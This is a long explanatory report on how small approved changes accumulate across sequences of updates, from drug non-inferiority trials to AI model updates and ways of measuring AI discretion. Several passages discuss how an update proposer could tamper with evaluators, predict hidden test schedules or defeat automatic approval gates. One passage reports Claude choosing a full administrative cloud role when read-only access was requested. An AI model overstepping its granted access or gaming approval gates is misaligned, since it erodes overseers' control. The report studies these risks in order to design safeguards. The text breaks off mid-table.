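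Mo, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, report that when 10% of patients switch treatments, the chance of a false approval can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. They also consider a chain of four treatments, each 10 points less effective than the one before, with a 10-point margin. If 30% of patients switch, each treatment has about an even chance of approval, and the fourth, which is 40 points worse than the original, has a 7% chance of becoming the standard of care. With perfect adherence, the chance of all four being approved is below one in a million.

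The remedies restore a fixed point of comparison. For migraine drugs, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) propose in *A victim of its own progress* that margins should depend partly on the comparator's original trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all lengths of a treatment course in a single trial, which avoids a chain of trials that each compare a shorter course with the last.

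### Updates to medical prediction software

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) asked whether bio-creep could also affect software that diagnoses disease. The FDA had just proposed letting companies agree on a procedure in advance and then release updates without a separate review of each one. Software is much easier to change than a drug, so a chain of updates can grow quickly. Later work, including certification methods from 2025 and 2026, extends this early study.

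The simulated software classifies people as sick or healthy. Its two endpoints are sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if it is better than the comparison version on at least one endpoint and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. Feng and colleagues compared six policies for approving updates.

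The table describes them and gives the final sensitivity in two of the simulations. Final specificity was always within one point of it.

| Policy | Rule for approving an update | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve every one | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | Acceptable against the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
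| Baseline | Acceptable against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC (bad approval count) | Acceptable against every approved version, with a cap on expected bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) | As BAC, but proven improvements earn more room for error | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, each proposal made one endpoint half a margin (2.5 points) worse and the other a quarter of a margin (1.25 points) better, and the endpoint that got worse alternated between proposals. Each proposal is acceptable compared with the previous version, but after two updates both endpoints are 1.25 points lower. After eight, both have lost the full 5-point margin, and the rule would still allow a ninth update.

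The Reset policy approved about nine updates over 200 time points, and both endpoints fell by about 7 points. BAC and BABR each approved about one update, and their endpoints fell by roughly a point or less. The Baseline policy did just as well here because it also had a fixed point of comparison.

Baseline failed in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 time points and then alternated between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. Once the software was much better than the first version, almost any decline still left it acceptable by comparison. Baseline approved about 42 updates, and the approved software got better and worse along with the proposals. Reset did slightly better than BAC because it requires less evidence for each approval. It also avoided Baseline's failure because it compares each version with its predecessor, so a version that is worse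 on both endpoints can pass only if the test makes an error. Reset is vulnerable mainly to trade-offs, where a gain on one endpoint is accepted in exchange for a larger loss on the other.

Comparing an update with every approved version prevents both failures. If the tests are error-free, no approved version can be more than 5 points below the best earlier result on either endpoint, however many updates are made, whereas under Reset the possible loss grows with every update.

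### The error budget and how it runs out

Any test can wrongly approve a bad proposal, and the risk of at least one bad approval grows with the number of proposals. BAC therefore has an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. The policy sets a maximum chance of wrongly approving each proposal and deducts that chance from the budget. If 15 proposals share the budget equally, each gets 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset. For the same power, a single test at 1.3% needs about 50% more data than one at 5%.

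The extra comparisons with older versions don't use more of the budget. BAC tests a proposal against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. It can approve a bad update only if it wrongly passes the first comparison that the update should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than for a single test.

If the window never ended, the budget would run out. A policy with a total budget of 0.2 that used half of what remained on each proposal would have to test the tenth at a level of 0.02%, and soon even large improvements would have little chance of passing. BAC avoids this by recovering its budget as old tests leave the window. But its guarantee is then a per-step limit again, with longer steps, because it covers only one window at a time and allows about two bad approvals over 150 time points.

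BABR caps the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks, which are versions that have proved better than the previous benchmark, so its budget recovers faster when the software improves. Feng and colleagues did not count ordinary approvals in the denominator because a developer could inflate that count by switching back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

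The stricter policies were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal improved both endpoints by 4 points, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole period under BAC, 75.7% under BABR, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% under Blind. When the developer retrained the same model on more data, the final versions were almost equally good under every policy that allowed updates.

All these results assume that the patients stay the same. Feng and colleagues also let performance rise and fall over time, with proposals that were worse than the current version on average. BAC still worked if all versions rose and fell together. If they did so at different times, a bad proposal could look better for a while and be approved, and BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. The end point exaggerates the damage, but BAC also did worse on average over the whole period, with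 69% compared with 71%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle the updates in between.

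## Defining a budget over a sequence of model updates

The BAC policy that Feng and colleagues tested on medical software protects a series of updates in two ways. It limits the expected number of bad approvals, and it compares every proposal with all the versions approved so far. Each protection amounts to a budget, and a policy can meet one while exceeding the other. An error budget caps the probability of any wrong approval over a sequence of tests, while a tolerance budget caps the total deviation over a sequence of changes.

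The company whose product moved 18 points over twelve versions would have stayed within any error budget. Every approval was correct under its 2-point rule, so there were no errors for stricter control to prevent.

An update can also exceed its own limit while the total loss stays within budget. Suppose a regulator lets each update lose up to 1 point and caps the total loss at 5. If a faulty test approves one update that loses 1.2 points, the approval is wrong, but the total is still well within the cap.

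### A certificate for each update

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. Such a proof is hard to get for a system that people can evaluate only through noisy tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate, which has a small, known chance of being wrong.

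The developer freezes the candidate, then draws fresh test examples and scores both the candidate and the current model on each one. Let X be the candidate's score minus the current model's, which lies between −1 and 1. One version of the certificate uses the same kind of betting as e-detectors. A fortune starts at 1, and each example multiplies it by 1 + λX, where λ is a fraction fixed in advance. The system adopts the candidate only if the fortune reaches 1/α. If the candidate is no better than the current model, the fortune doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

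Using the same α every time would let the risk build up over many attempts. Wu and colleagues therefore give attempt number k the level

α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1))

where δ is the error budget for the whole sequence. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second 0.0083 and the tenth 0.00045. The fortune has to reach 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. Each level equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so when the levels are added up, everything cancels except δ minus a shrinking remainder. The total never exceeds δ, however long the sequence runs.

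At attempt k, the chance of adopting a candidate that isn't an improvement is at most α(k), whatever happened before. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance of ever adopting a non-improvement is therefore at most α(1) + α(2) + …, which is at most δ.

The attempts don't have to be independent, so a developer may use everything learned from earlier failures to design the next candidate. But failed attempts also use up their share of the budget, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

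### What the shrinking levels cost

Later candidates need stronger evidence, so fewer real improvements pass when the amount of test data is fixed. Wu and colleagues calculated the pass rate for a candidate that beats the current model in 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. The last column gives the highest pass rate any test could achieve at the same level with the same data.

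| Attempt | Level | Chance of approval, betting test | Chance of approval, best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

More data solves most of this. By a formula in the same paper, about 2,030 comparisons are enough for an 80% chance of approving this candidate on the first attempt, and about 4,040 are enough on the fortieth. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so an error budget for a long sequence requires fairly little extra data per attempt, as long as fresh test data keep coming.

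Using shrinking levels can still do more harm than good. In one set of simulations with improvements of this size and smaller, and 40 proposals per run, testing every candidate at 0.05 let through at least one non-improving update in 3.95% of runs. The shrinking levels cut that to 0.15%, but almost all the mistakes they prevented were harmless updates that changed nothing. They also cut the average number of real improvements per run from 1.30 to 0.32.

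Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a small image classifier. The first candidate corrected the current model's errors on 3,941 of 25,000 test draws and introduced new errors on 954, so the system adopted it. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points better in development, but it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the system kept the first. Two attempts show that the procedure runs, but they are far too few to check its error rate.

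All of this depends on an evaluator that the candidates can't tamper with. A candidate that could edit the test, see the test data early or reset the count of attempts could get anything approved. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, access to the test data, the code for the certificate and the record of spent budget in a protected layer, which they assume works. Changing the layer requires a new argument that the guarantee still holds. The assumption is getting harder to satisfy as AI systems do more to build their own successors, since they may also be writing the tests.

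Because every certificate requires an improvement, this error budget ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified score never falls over the sequence of updates. But it doesn't limit how far the score rises or how much anything outside the score changes. If each new model is better at its tasks and also makes slightly more decisions on its own, discretion can grow without limit even if every certificate is correct.

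### Correct approvals that add up

Many updates have a goal other than a higher score, such as making a model cheaper to run without making it worse. The natural test for such an update allows a small drop in score. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) gives an error budget for a sequence of these tests.

The protocol, DISCERN, relies on the fact that two models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers. A developer can run both on live traffic and count the disagreements without knowing any correct answers. If the models disagree on less than 1% of inputs, the new one can't be more than 1 point less accurate. If they disagree more often, people need to label only a sample of the disagreements. In tests on 785 pairs of models, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Among those that needed labels, the median was 327, compared with 2,906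 for labelling all sampled traffic.

Each audit can end in a verdict that the update is safe, meaning it loses less than a tolerance ε, or in an alarm that it is worse. For a sequence, Balachandran gives each audit its own error level and requires the levels to total at most the budget. By the union bound, the chance of any false verdict in the sequence is then within the budget.

Balachandran concludes that this "rules out bio-creep in the family-wise sense". The family-wise guarantee is only that no update loses more than its own tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 point and an update changes 0.4% of the answers, all from right to wrong, the disagreement rate is below 1%, so DISCERN can correctly declare the update safe without any labels. Ten such updates in a row, each affecting different inputs, lose 4 points in total, which is bio-creep even though the error budget is intact.

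A tolerance of zero for each update would prevent small losses from adding up, but no finite test can show that a model is exactly as good as the last one. A developer can either require a real improvement each time, as in a Statistical Gödel Machine, or allow a small loss per update and set a separate limit on the total loss.

Both kinds of budget also need to require evidence that an update's losses are acceptable, because noisy tests can easily miss harm. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compared two release rules in a simulation where an update's loss slightly exceeded the tolerance in one of 32 groups of test cases. Releasing the update unless a test detected harm let it through 99.7% of the time, while requiring evidence of an acceptable loss in every group let it through 2.6% of the time.

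Testing more candidates also raises the chance that a harmful one passes. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data without correcting for multiple comparisons, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level among the candidates cut this to 3.0%.

### A tolerance budget along a chain of reference models

The simplest tolerance budget limits how far each new version may fall below one stored model, called the reference model. If the limit is 2 points, the total loss is at most 2 points after any number of updates. The reference model may become obsolete, however, and once it is replaced, losses are measured from the new one.

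Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, treats the replacement of a reference as a change that needs its own test. This bridge test compares the new reference with the old one and has its own tolerance. Suppose that a developer has replaced the original reference A(0) three times, by A(1), A(2) and A(3), and that the current model is A. Write Q for the true average score. Then

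Q(A) − Q(A(0)) = [Q(A) − Q(A(3))] + [Q(A(3)) − Q(A(2))] + [Q(A(2)) − Q(A(1))] + [Q(A(1)) − Q(A(0))]

because every score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the current model may lose 2 points against its reference, and each replacement may lose 1 point, the first bracket is at least −2 and each of the others is at least −1. The current model is therefore at most 5 points worse than the original.

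The bound depends on how often the reference changed, not on how many models the developer released. A hundred updates under the same four references could lose at most 5 points.

The bridge tests are noisy, so Lonkar adds a single error budget that covers them and all the ordinary approvals. The tolerances determine the size of the bound (5 points), and the error budget determines the probability that it holds (say, 95%).

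Lonkar's theorem makes the accumulated loss explicit but doesn't set a fixed cap on it. A fourth replacement would raise the limit to 6 points, and a fifth to 7. To turn the formula into a budget, someone has to set a maximum total in advance and refuse further replacements once that total is used up.

Shrinking the tolerance at each replacement would let the sequence continue indefinitely, but the data needed would grow quickly. Shrinking the error levels takes little extra data, whereas halving a tolerance roughly quadruples the data needed to test it. Tolerances of 1 point, then a half, then a quarter would never add up to more than 2 points, but the tenth replacement would have a tolerance of 1/512 of a point and need about 260,000 times as much data as the first.

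Under Lonkar's planning formula, even the first test in a sequence needs about 85,000 observations per measured quantity if the candidate clears its threshold by 10 points. The hundredth test needs 232,000 under the same condition. A new reference that is exactly as good as the old one clears a 1-point tolerance by only 1 point, so the first test would need about 8.5 million observations. The formula is conservative, and better statistical bounds would require fewer observations, but a small tolerance requires many under any method.

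Most of those observations are used to check the evaluator, for example by comparing an automatic grader with human judgement. An update can change a model's style in a way that happens to raise the grader's scores. In Lonkar's simulation, the grader scored new candidates 25 points too high. A rule without this check accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, and the full rule did so in none. When the sample used for the check understated the grader's error, the full rule accepted a harmful update in every run. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real agent.

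The addition also works only if every bridge test uses the same measure and the same mix of tasks. This is difficult because developers often replace a reference when the tasks have changed. If a developer retires an old model and its test together, no bridge test connects the old reference to the new one, and the count restarts from zero. To preserve the count, the developer has to run the old test on the new reference as well, even if few people still care about the old tasks.

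### Counting decisions changed outside a declared scope

A tolerance budget can also count changed decisions instead of lost points. This count is of some use to regulators. The EU's AI Act exempts some predetermined changes from a new assessment, much as the FDA does for medical devices, and both rules rely on an update changing only what its developer said it would.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) offer a way to check this. Before training, the developer declares the kind of input on which the model's behaviour should change, such as medical questions, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration so that nobody can change it later. After training, the old and new models answer the same inputs. Every decision that differs outside the declared scope counts as leakage, whether the new answer is better or worse, so the check doesn't require knowing the correct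 answers.

For a sequence of T updates, let ℓ(t) be the share of all inputs that lie outside the scope of update t and on which that update changes the decision. Then

share of inputs outside every scope on which the first and last models differ ≤ ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)

Suppose the first and last models disagree on an input outside all the declared scopes. Then at least one pair of consecutive models must also disagree on it. The update between them changed a decision outside its own scope, so its leakage includes this input. Four updates that each leak 2% can therefore change at most 8% of decisions outside the declared scopes. The total reaches 8% only if the updates affect different inputs and none of them undoes an earlier change.

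Usama and Qadir measured leakage by training narrow updates on open models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and testing them mainly on multiple-choice questions. Only about 7–36% of the decisions that their medical, legal and news-filing updates changed were inside the declared scope. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B changed 22.1% of decisions on medical questions and 9.9% on everything else. Since most of the traffic wasn't medical, two thirds of the changed decisions fell outside the scope.

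Accuracy figures showed almost none of this. The medical update raised accuracy outside its scope by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of decisions there switched between right and wrong.

Anchoring, a method that penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's decisions on a set of unlabelled prompts, reduced the leakage. Its stronger setting cut the medical update's leakage from 9.9% to 1.4%, and a few hundred to a few thousand test inputs were then usually enough to certify that an anchored update leaked less than 5%. Results were worse in one model family, Mistral, and on Qwen anchoring removed part of the medical update's small gain.

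Usama and Qadir also applied four updates (medical, legal, news filing and a set of edited facts), each on top of the last. The table gives the drift from the original model outside all four scopes.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, measured drift | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Anchored training, measured drift | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Anchored training, limit from adding four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
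| Anchored training, limit from comparing the last model with the first | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Adding up the certificates gives a limit about three times the measured drift, while one direct comparison with the stored original gives a limit only about a percentage point above that drift. The sum is useful for planning, before the later models exist. Once they exist, a developer who has kept the original can measure the total drift much more precisely by comparing against it directly.

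The bound has other weaknesses as a budget. At 5% leakage per update, it reaches 100% after 20 updates and then rules out nothing. It also excludes changes inside the declared scopes. The four scopes here together covered about two fifths of the test traffic, and a developer who declares a new scope with every update could eventually exempt all of it. An average can also hide a concentrated change. One anchored update had only 5.3% leakage overall on Qwen but changed about nine in ten decisions on one group of closely related questions.

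The method fails for open-ended chat. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process prompts in different batches, and these differences grow over a long answer. Rerunning the same model with another batch size changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's. No update could be certified at 5% or even 10%, because rerunning the old model alone changed more than 10% of answers. This kind of budget therefore needs either outputs that amount to a definite decision or a way of running models that gives the same answer every time.

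### Ten updates of one unit each

Suppose that someone has found a suitable unit, and each update may move a model by 1 unit in either direction. The stack-up formulas give the total that a sequence can reach. For ten updates:

- in the worst case, 10 × 1 = 10 units
- if the changes are independent and centred on zero, √10, or about 3.2 units
- with a mean shift of 20% of the tolerance, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.16, or about 4.5 units

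The next table adds a case in which every pair of changes has a correlation of 0.5. Its last column gives the limit on each of ten updates that corresponds to a total of 5 units.

| Assumption | Total after 10 updates | Total after 40 updates | Limit per update for a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and centred | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 20% mean shift | 4.5 | 13 | 1.1 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 7.4 | 29 | 0.67 |
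| Worst case | 10 | 40 | 0.50 |

The choice of assumption changes the permitted step by a factor of three over ten updates and changes the total by a factor of six after forty updates.

The root-sum-square figure of 3.2 is the hardest to defend for AI models, because a developer chooses the direction of an update, whereas plates from a well-run factory vary by accident. The same company usually trains successive models for the same customers, with overlapping data and methods, and often builds each model from the last. If customers want agents that ask fewer questions, the company will be under pressure to make every generation ask fewer.

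Usama and Qadir's data contain signs of both a shared cause and a shared direction. Of the decisions that a medical or legal update changed outside its scope, 74–85% were also changed by at least two other models, mostly because the original model had been close to undecided on them. The news-filing update also had a strong direction. It was meant to move science and technology stories to the business category, which was always option C in the training data. This accidental pattern pushed thousands of unrelated answers to option C, accounting for 82–84% of the decisions the update changed outside the news questions.

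If two updates change the same decision, a count of changed decisions includes it only once, which is one reason why the measured drift over four updates was well below the sum. But distances in the same direction add in full, so two updates that each move a model half a unit towards acting without approval move it one unit in total. The limit for a budget on distance should therefore be closer to the worst case than the four-update experiment might suggest.

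The trustworthiness scores in *The Moving Target* moved in both directions, which is some evidence against a limit of 0.5 units per update. If discretion also moved in both directions, that limit would block many harmless changes. Discretion is unlikely to move that way where developers widen it on purpose.

A developer also has only one line of models, so it can't scrap the few bad results as a factory can. It may not be able to take back discretion once customers rely on it.

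For deliberate increases, the worst-case sum is the right rule. It is hardly pessimistic, because ten deliberate steps of 1 unit in the same direction add up to exactly 10. For unintended changes, the mean-shift formula is a reasonable forecast if past updates give some idea of the shift, but it is a risky basis for a hard limit because the shift may grow when the developer's incentives change. The root-sum-square total is suitable only where records show that changes go in both directions and have no common cause.

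### When every approved update makes things worse

The gate that approves updates can be the shared cause. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) constructs a sequence in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one, without any noise or deception.

Suppose a test has ten tasks, each with a fixed time limit. The original program can solve all ten but takes slightly too long on each, so its measured score is zero. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another that it used to solve slowly.

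| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In general, with 2k tasks, k updates raise the measured score from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

Neither budget would stop this. Every certificate of improvement is correct for the timed test, so there are no wrong approvals to count. A tolerance budget based on the same test would show no loss, even with the original program as a fixed reference, because each version scores higher than the original. Both budgets cover only what the test measures, and here the whole loss occurs beyond its time limit.

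The example is artificial, but the mechanism is ordinary. Short tests take fewer resources than long ones, so developers run them more often. A series of updates selected on short tests may therefore worsen behaviour that only a long test would reveal, such as how an agent acts over several days of unsupervised work.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the quick test for each round and occasionally running one with a longer time limit. In the example, a long enough limit would let the test count the slow solutions and reveal the loss at once. If the developer runs the long test after every third update, the model can lose up to three tasks between runs. The long test also needs a fixed baseline. Version 3 is three tasks worse than the original but only one worse than version 2, so a rule that allows a loss of one task per step would still pass it.

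The remedy is partial because the longer test also has a time limit, and the same construction works against any fixed limit if the slow solutions are slow enough. It is an open question how fast the drift can grow when the system proposing the updates adapts to the schedule of long tests. Keeping the schedule secret may help for a while. But Moser and colleagues point out that a proposer can learn to predict a hidden gate from the updates the gate accepts and rejects, and it could probably learn to predict a hidden schedule too.

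They also prove, more generally, that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if the candidates may be arbitrary programs. The proof builds a candidate that runs the gate on itself and then acts so that it is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Putting the evaluator in a protected layer doesn't prevent this, because the candidate only has to compute the gate's decision, not change it. The theorem covers fully automatic gates and leaves open what a gate can achieve if it sometimes refers decisions to a person.

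## What could be counted as AI discretion

A tolerance budget needs a unit. Plates are measured in millimetres, but discretion has no agreed unit, partly because the word covers several things. If a company lets a coding agent delete files without asking, it has granted the agent discretion. If the agent then deletes 30 files in a week and nobody checks, it has exercised that discretion. If it requests an administrator's account when read access would be enough, it is seeking more discretion. And if its written principles require it to protect users' work but don't cover old backups, it has to use its own judgement in that case.

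An agent's permissions and the model's tendency to request them can move in different directions. For example, a company might cut the agent's permissions just as a new round of training makes the model more likely to request them.

### Discretion that people grant

Permissions are the easiest to count, because people write them down in settings files. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain system commands without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

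People also give an agent more discretion as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Someone who counts discretion only at each release could mistake this change in users for a change in the model.

A waived approval is a poor unit, though, because some approvals involve much more decision-making than others. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even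 so, a budget that counted every waived approval equally would count the removal of a check that rarely worked as much as any other. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so waiving one plan approval probably hands over much more discretion than waiving one command approval.

Organisations often sum up a set of permissions as a level. A scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang published in 2025 has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose another for the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work:

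- A1: a person carries out each task by calling the agent
- A2: the agent recommends, and a person acts
- A3: the agent acts under supervision, and its actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard
- A4: people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps
- A5: people set only policies, and the agent runs operations within them

They rate capability on a separate scale. Capability caps the permitted level but doesn't determine it. One of their own data engineering agents has a high capability level and a lower permitted level. Separating the two helps track discretion across generations, because a more capable model uses none of the budget unless someone also lets it do more.

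For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered 30 agents, each of which had to reach at least level 2 on the user-role scale. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent, including its approval requirements and emergency stops, but relied on public sources and didn't test the agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries, so an outside body couldn't keep a budget from published documents alone. The entry criteria and many of the questions also changed after the 2024 edition, so the two editions are hard to join into a series.

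### Discretion that agents exercise

An agent may have authority that it seldom uses. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, therefore measure autonomy from the tasks an agent carries out. Let N be the number of tasks, I the number that the agent set itself while planning, and C the number on which it consulted someone. Then

initiative rate: IR = I/N

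consultation rate: CR = C/N

autonomy score: AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative and add up to one.

Trumpler and colleagues tried the score on a simulated beer supply chain, with AI agents running a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. The agents' prompts were spread evenly from leaving every decision to the user to leaving the user out completely. The scores still averaged 0.83, and few were low, so an instruction to involve people is a poor guide to how often an agent does it. The simulated user also approved every request, so the score counted consultations that could never change anything. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, which fits the score's intended use as a measure of who makes decisions rather than how good they are.

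Data from real use are harder to interpret. One measure is how long Claude Code works before stopping, which Anthropic calls an imperfect proxy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work sooner. The longest stretches grew, but the median stayed around 45 seconds, so the trend depends on which sessions one counts. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. But experienced users, who let more actions run without approval, also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

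The share of an agent's actions that involve people also depends on the mix of tasks. Among customers who build on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If simple tasks fell from 80% to 50% of an agent's work, the overall share would drop from 83% to 77% even if people's involvement in each kind of task stayed the same.

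Rates also leave out volume. Coding agents now work on more than twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If the rate of consultation stays constant, doubling use also doubles the number of decisions that nobody looked at.

The amount of work AI does is an even looser guide to its discretion. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, but human developers then review it. AI could write most of a company's code and still make only one in ten code changes without a person steering or contributing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that could happen with very little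 change in who makes the decisions.

### Discretion that a model seeks

A model seeks discretion when it makes choices that would expand its role beyond what its task requires. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. Claude may just have been careless and chosen a role that was sure to work, but a count of behaviour would include the case whatever the cause.

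The obvious measure is the share of tasks in which an agent requests or takes more access than it needs, which requires someone to decide in advance what each task needs. Counting requests alone would be misleading. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops on its own, 12% of the stops are to request missing credentials or access and 11% are to get approval before acting. The task often requires the first kind of request, and the second returns a decision to a person. A model that took access without asking would score better on such a count. Test batteries can present these choices under controlled conditions, though their results carry sampling error.

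### Judgement left open by written principles

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, offer the most developed formulas for this kind of discretion. They take pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask, for each principle separately, which response follows it better. The answer is +1 for one response, −1 for the other and 0 for neither. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

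- consensus: at least one principle has a preference, and no two disagree
- conflict: at least two principles disagree
- indifference: every principle gives 0

In cases of conflict or indifference, the principles don't settle which response is better, so the person or model choosing has to use judgement. Buyl and colleagues call this person or model the annotator, and measure its choices in three ways. Discretion arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs on which the annotator goes against the consensus. Principle supremacy is the share of conflicts between two given principles in which the annotator sides with the first. Discretion discrepancy compares two annotators by ranking the principles according to the priority each annotator gives them. It is the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order.

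The rankings come from weights that work like chess ratings. If the principles c and c′ have weights w(c) and w(c′), the predicted chance that the annotator sides with c is

1 / (1 + exp(w(c′) − w(c)))

and the weights are those that best fit all the observed conflicts.

Suppose that helpfulness and avoiding harm conflict on 15 of 100 pairs. The old model favours helpfulness on nine of them and the new model on 12. The supremacy of helpfulness over avoiding harm has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, and the gap between their weights, if there are no other principles, has risen from 0.41 to 1.39. The share of pairs that require judgement hasn't changed, because it depends only on the principles and the test pairs. A developer could change that share by editing the principles, without changing the model. Adding a principle, for instance, tends to reduce indifference and increase conflict. If the principles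 and test pairs stay the same, only the way models use their latitude can drift from one model to the next.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public sets of human preferences. The principles conflicted on 15–20% of the pairs. Human annotators went against a consensus of the principles 28.9% of the time on one set and 14.4% on the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o also judged which response each principle favoured, so this figure mostly measures its consistency with its own judgments.

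On the first set, the discrepancy with the human ranking was 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3, all models from 2024. A random ranking would average 50%. On the second set, DeepSeek-V3's discrepancy was 16%, so the choice of test cases can matter more than the choice of model. The standard errors on the first set were 5 to 7 percentage points, too large to detect a shift of a few points between generations.

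The discrepancy formula doesn't require a human, so a developer could instead compare each generation with a stored reference model. The total movement could then never exceed the sum of the movements at each step, as a budget requires. But the formula counts all 210 pairs of principles equally, so a swap between avoiding cruelty and being helpful uses no more of the budget than a swap between two principles that hardly ever matter.

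### Levels, permissions and composite scores

Most of the other measures can't be added even in that limited sense. Autonomy levels are ordinal, meaning that they are ranked but the distances between them aren't defined. The levels on the ExxonMobil scale could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 or 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either set. Suppose a company can either raise two agents from A1 to A2 or raise one agent from A3 to A5. Each option uses 2 units under the first set of numbers, but under the second, the two small increases use 2 units in total and the single large one uses 12.

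The steps also differ in kind. Going from A2 to A3 turns advice into action, while going from A3 to A4 removes supervision from actions that may be irreversible. Because the levels are coarse, an agent could go from ten unsupervised minutes to ten unsupervised hours without leaving A4, so a budget counted in levels would record a long series of small increases as zero.

The risk of a set of permissions isn't the sum of their separate risks, because permissions interact. An agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send messages out. If a reviewer scores each permission separately as zero risk, the total is zero even for an agent that has both. Checking pairs of permissions helps, but ten permissions make 45 pairs, an eleventh adds ten more, and some dangers require three permissions at once.

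Permissions can also overlap. Anthropic considers a rule that lets an agent run any Python program practically the same as letting it run any command. Once a user has written that rule, a separate permission to delete files doesn't let the agent do anything new.

Composite scores have a different defect, which the autonomy score of Trumpler and colleagues can illustrate. In this example, which uses invented figures, each generation carries out 100 tasks and both weights are 0.5.

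| Generation | Tasks the agent set itself | Tasks with a consultation | Autonomy score | Self-set tasks done without consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 | 20 |
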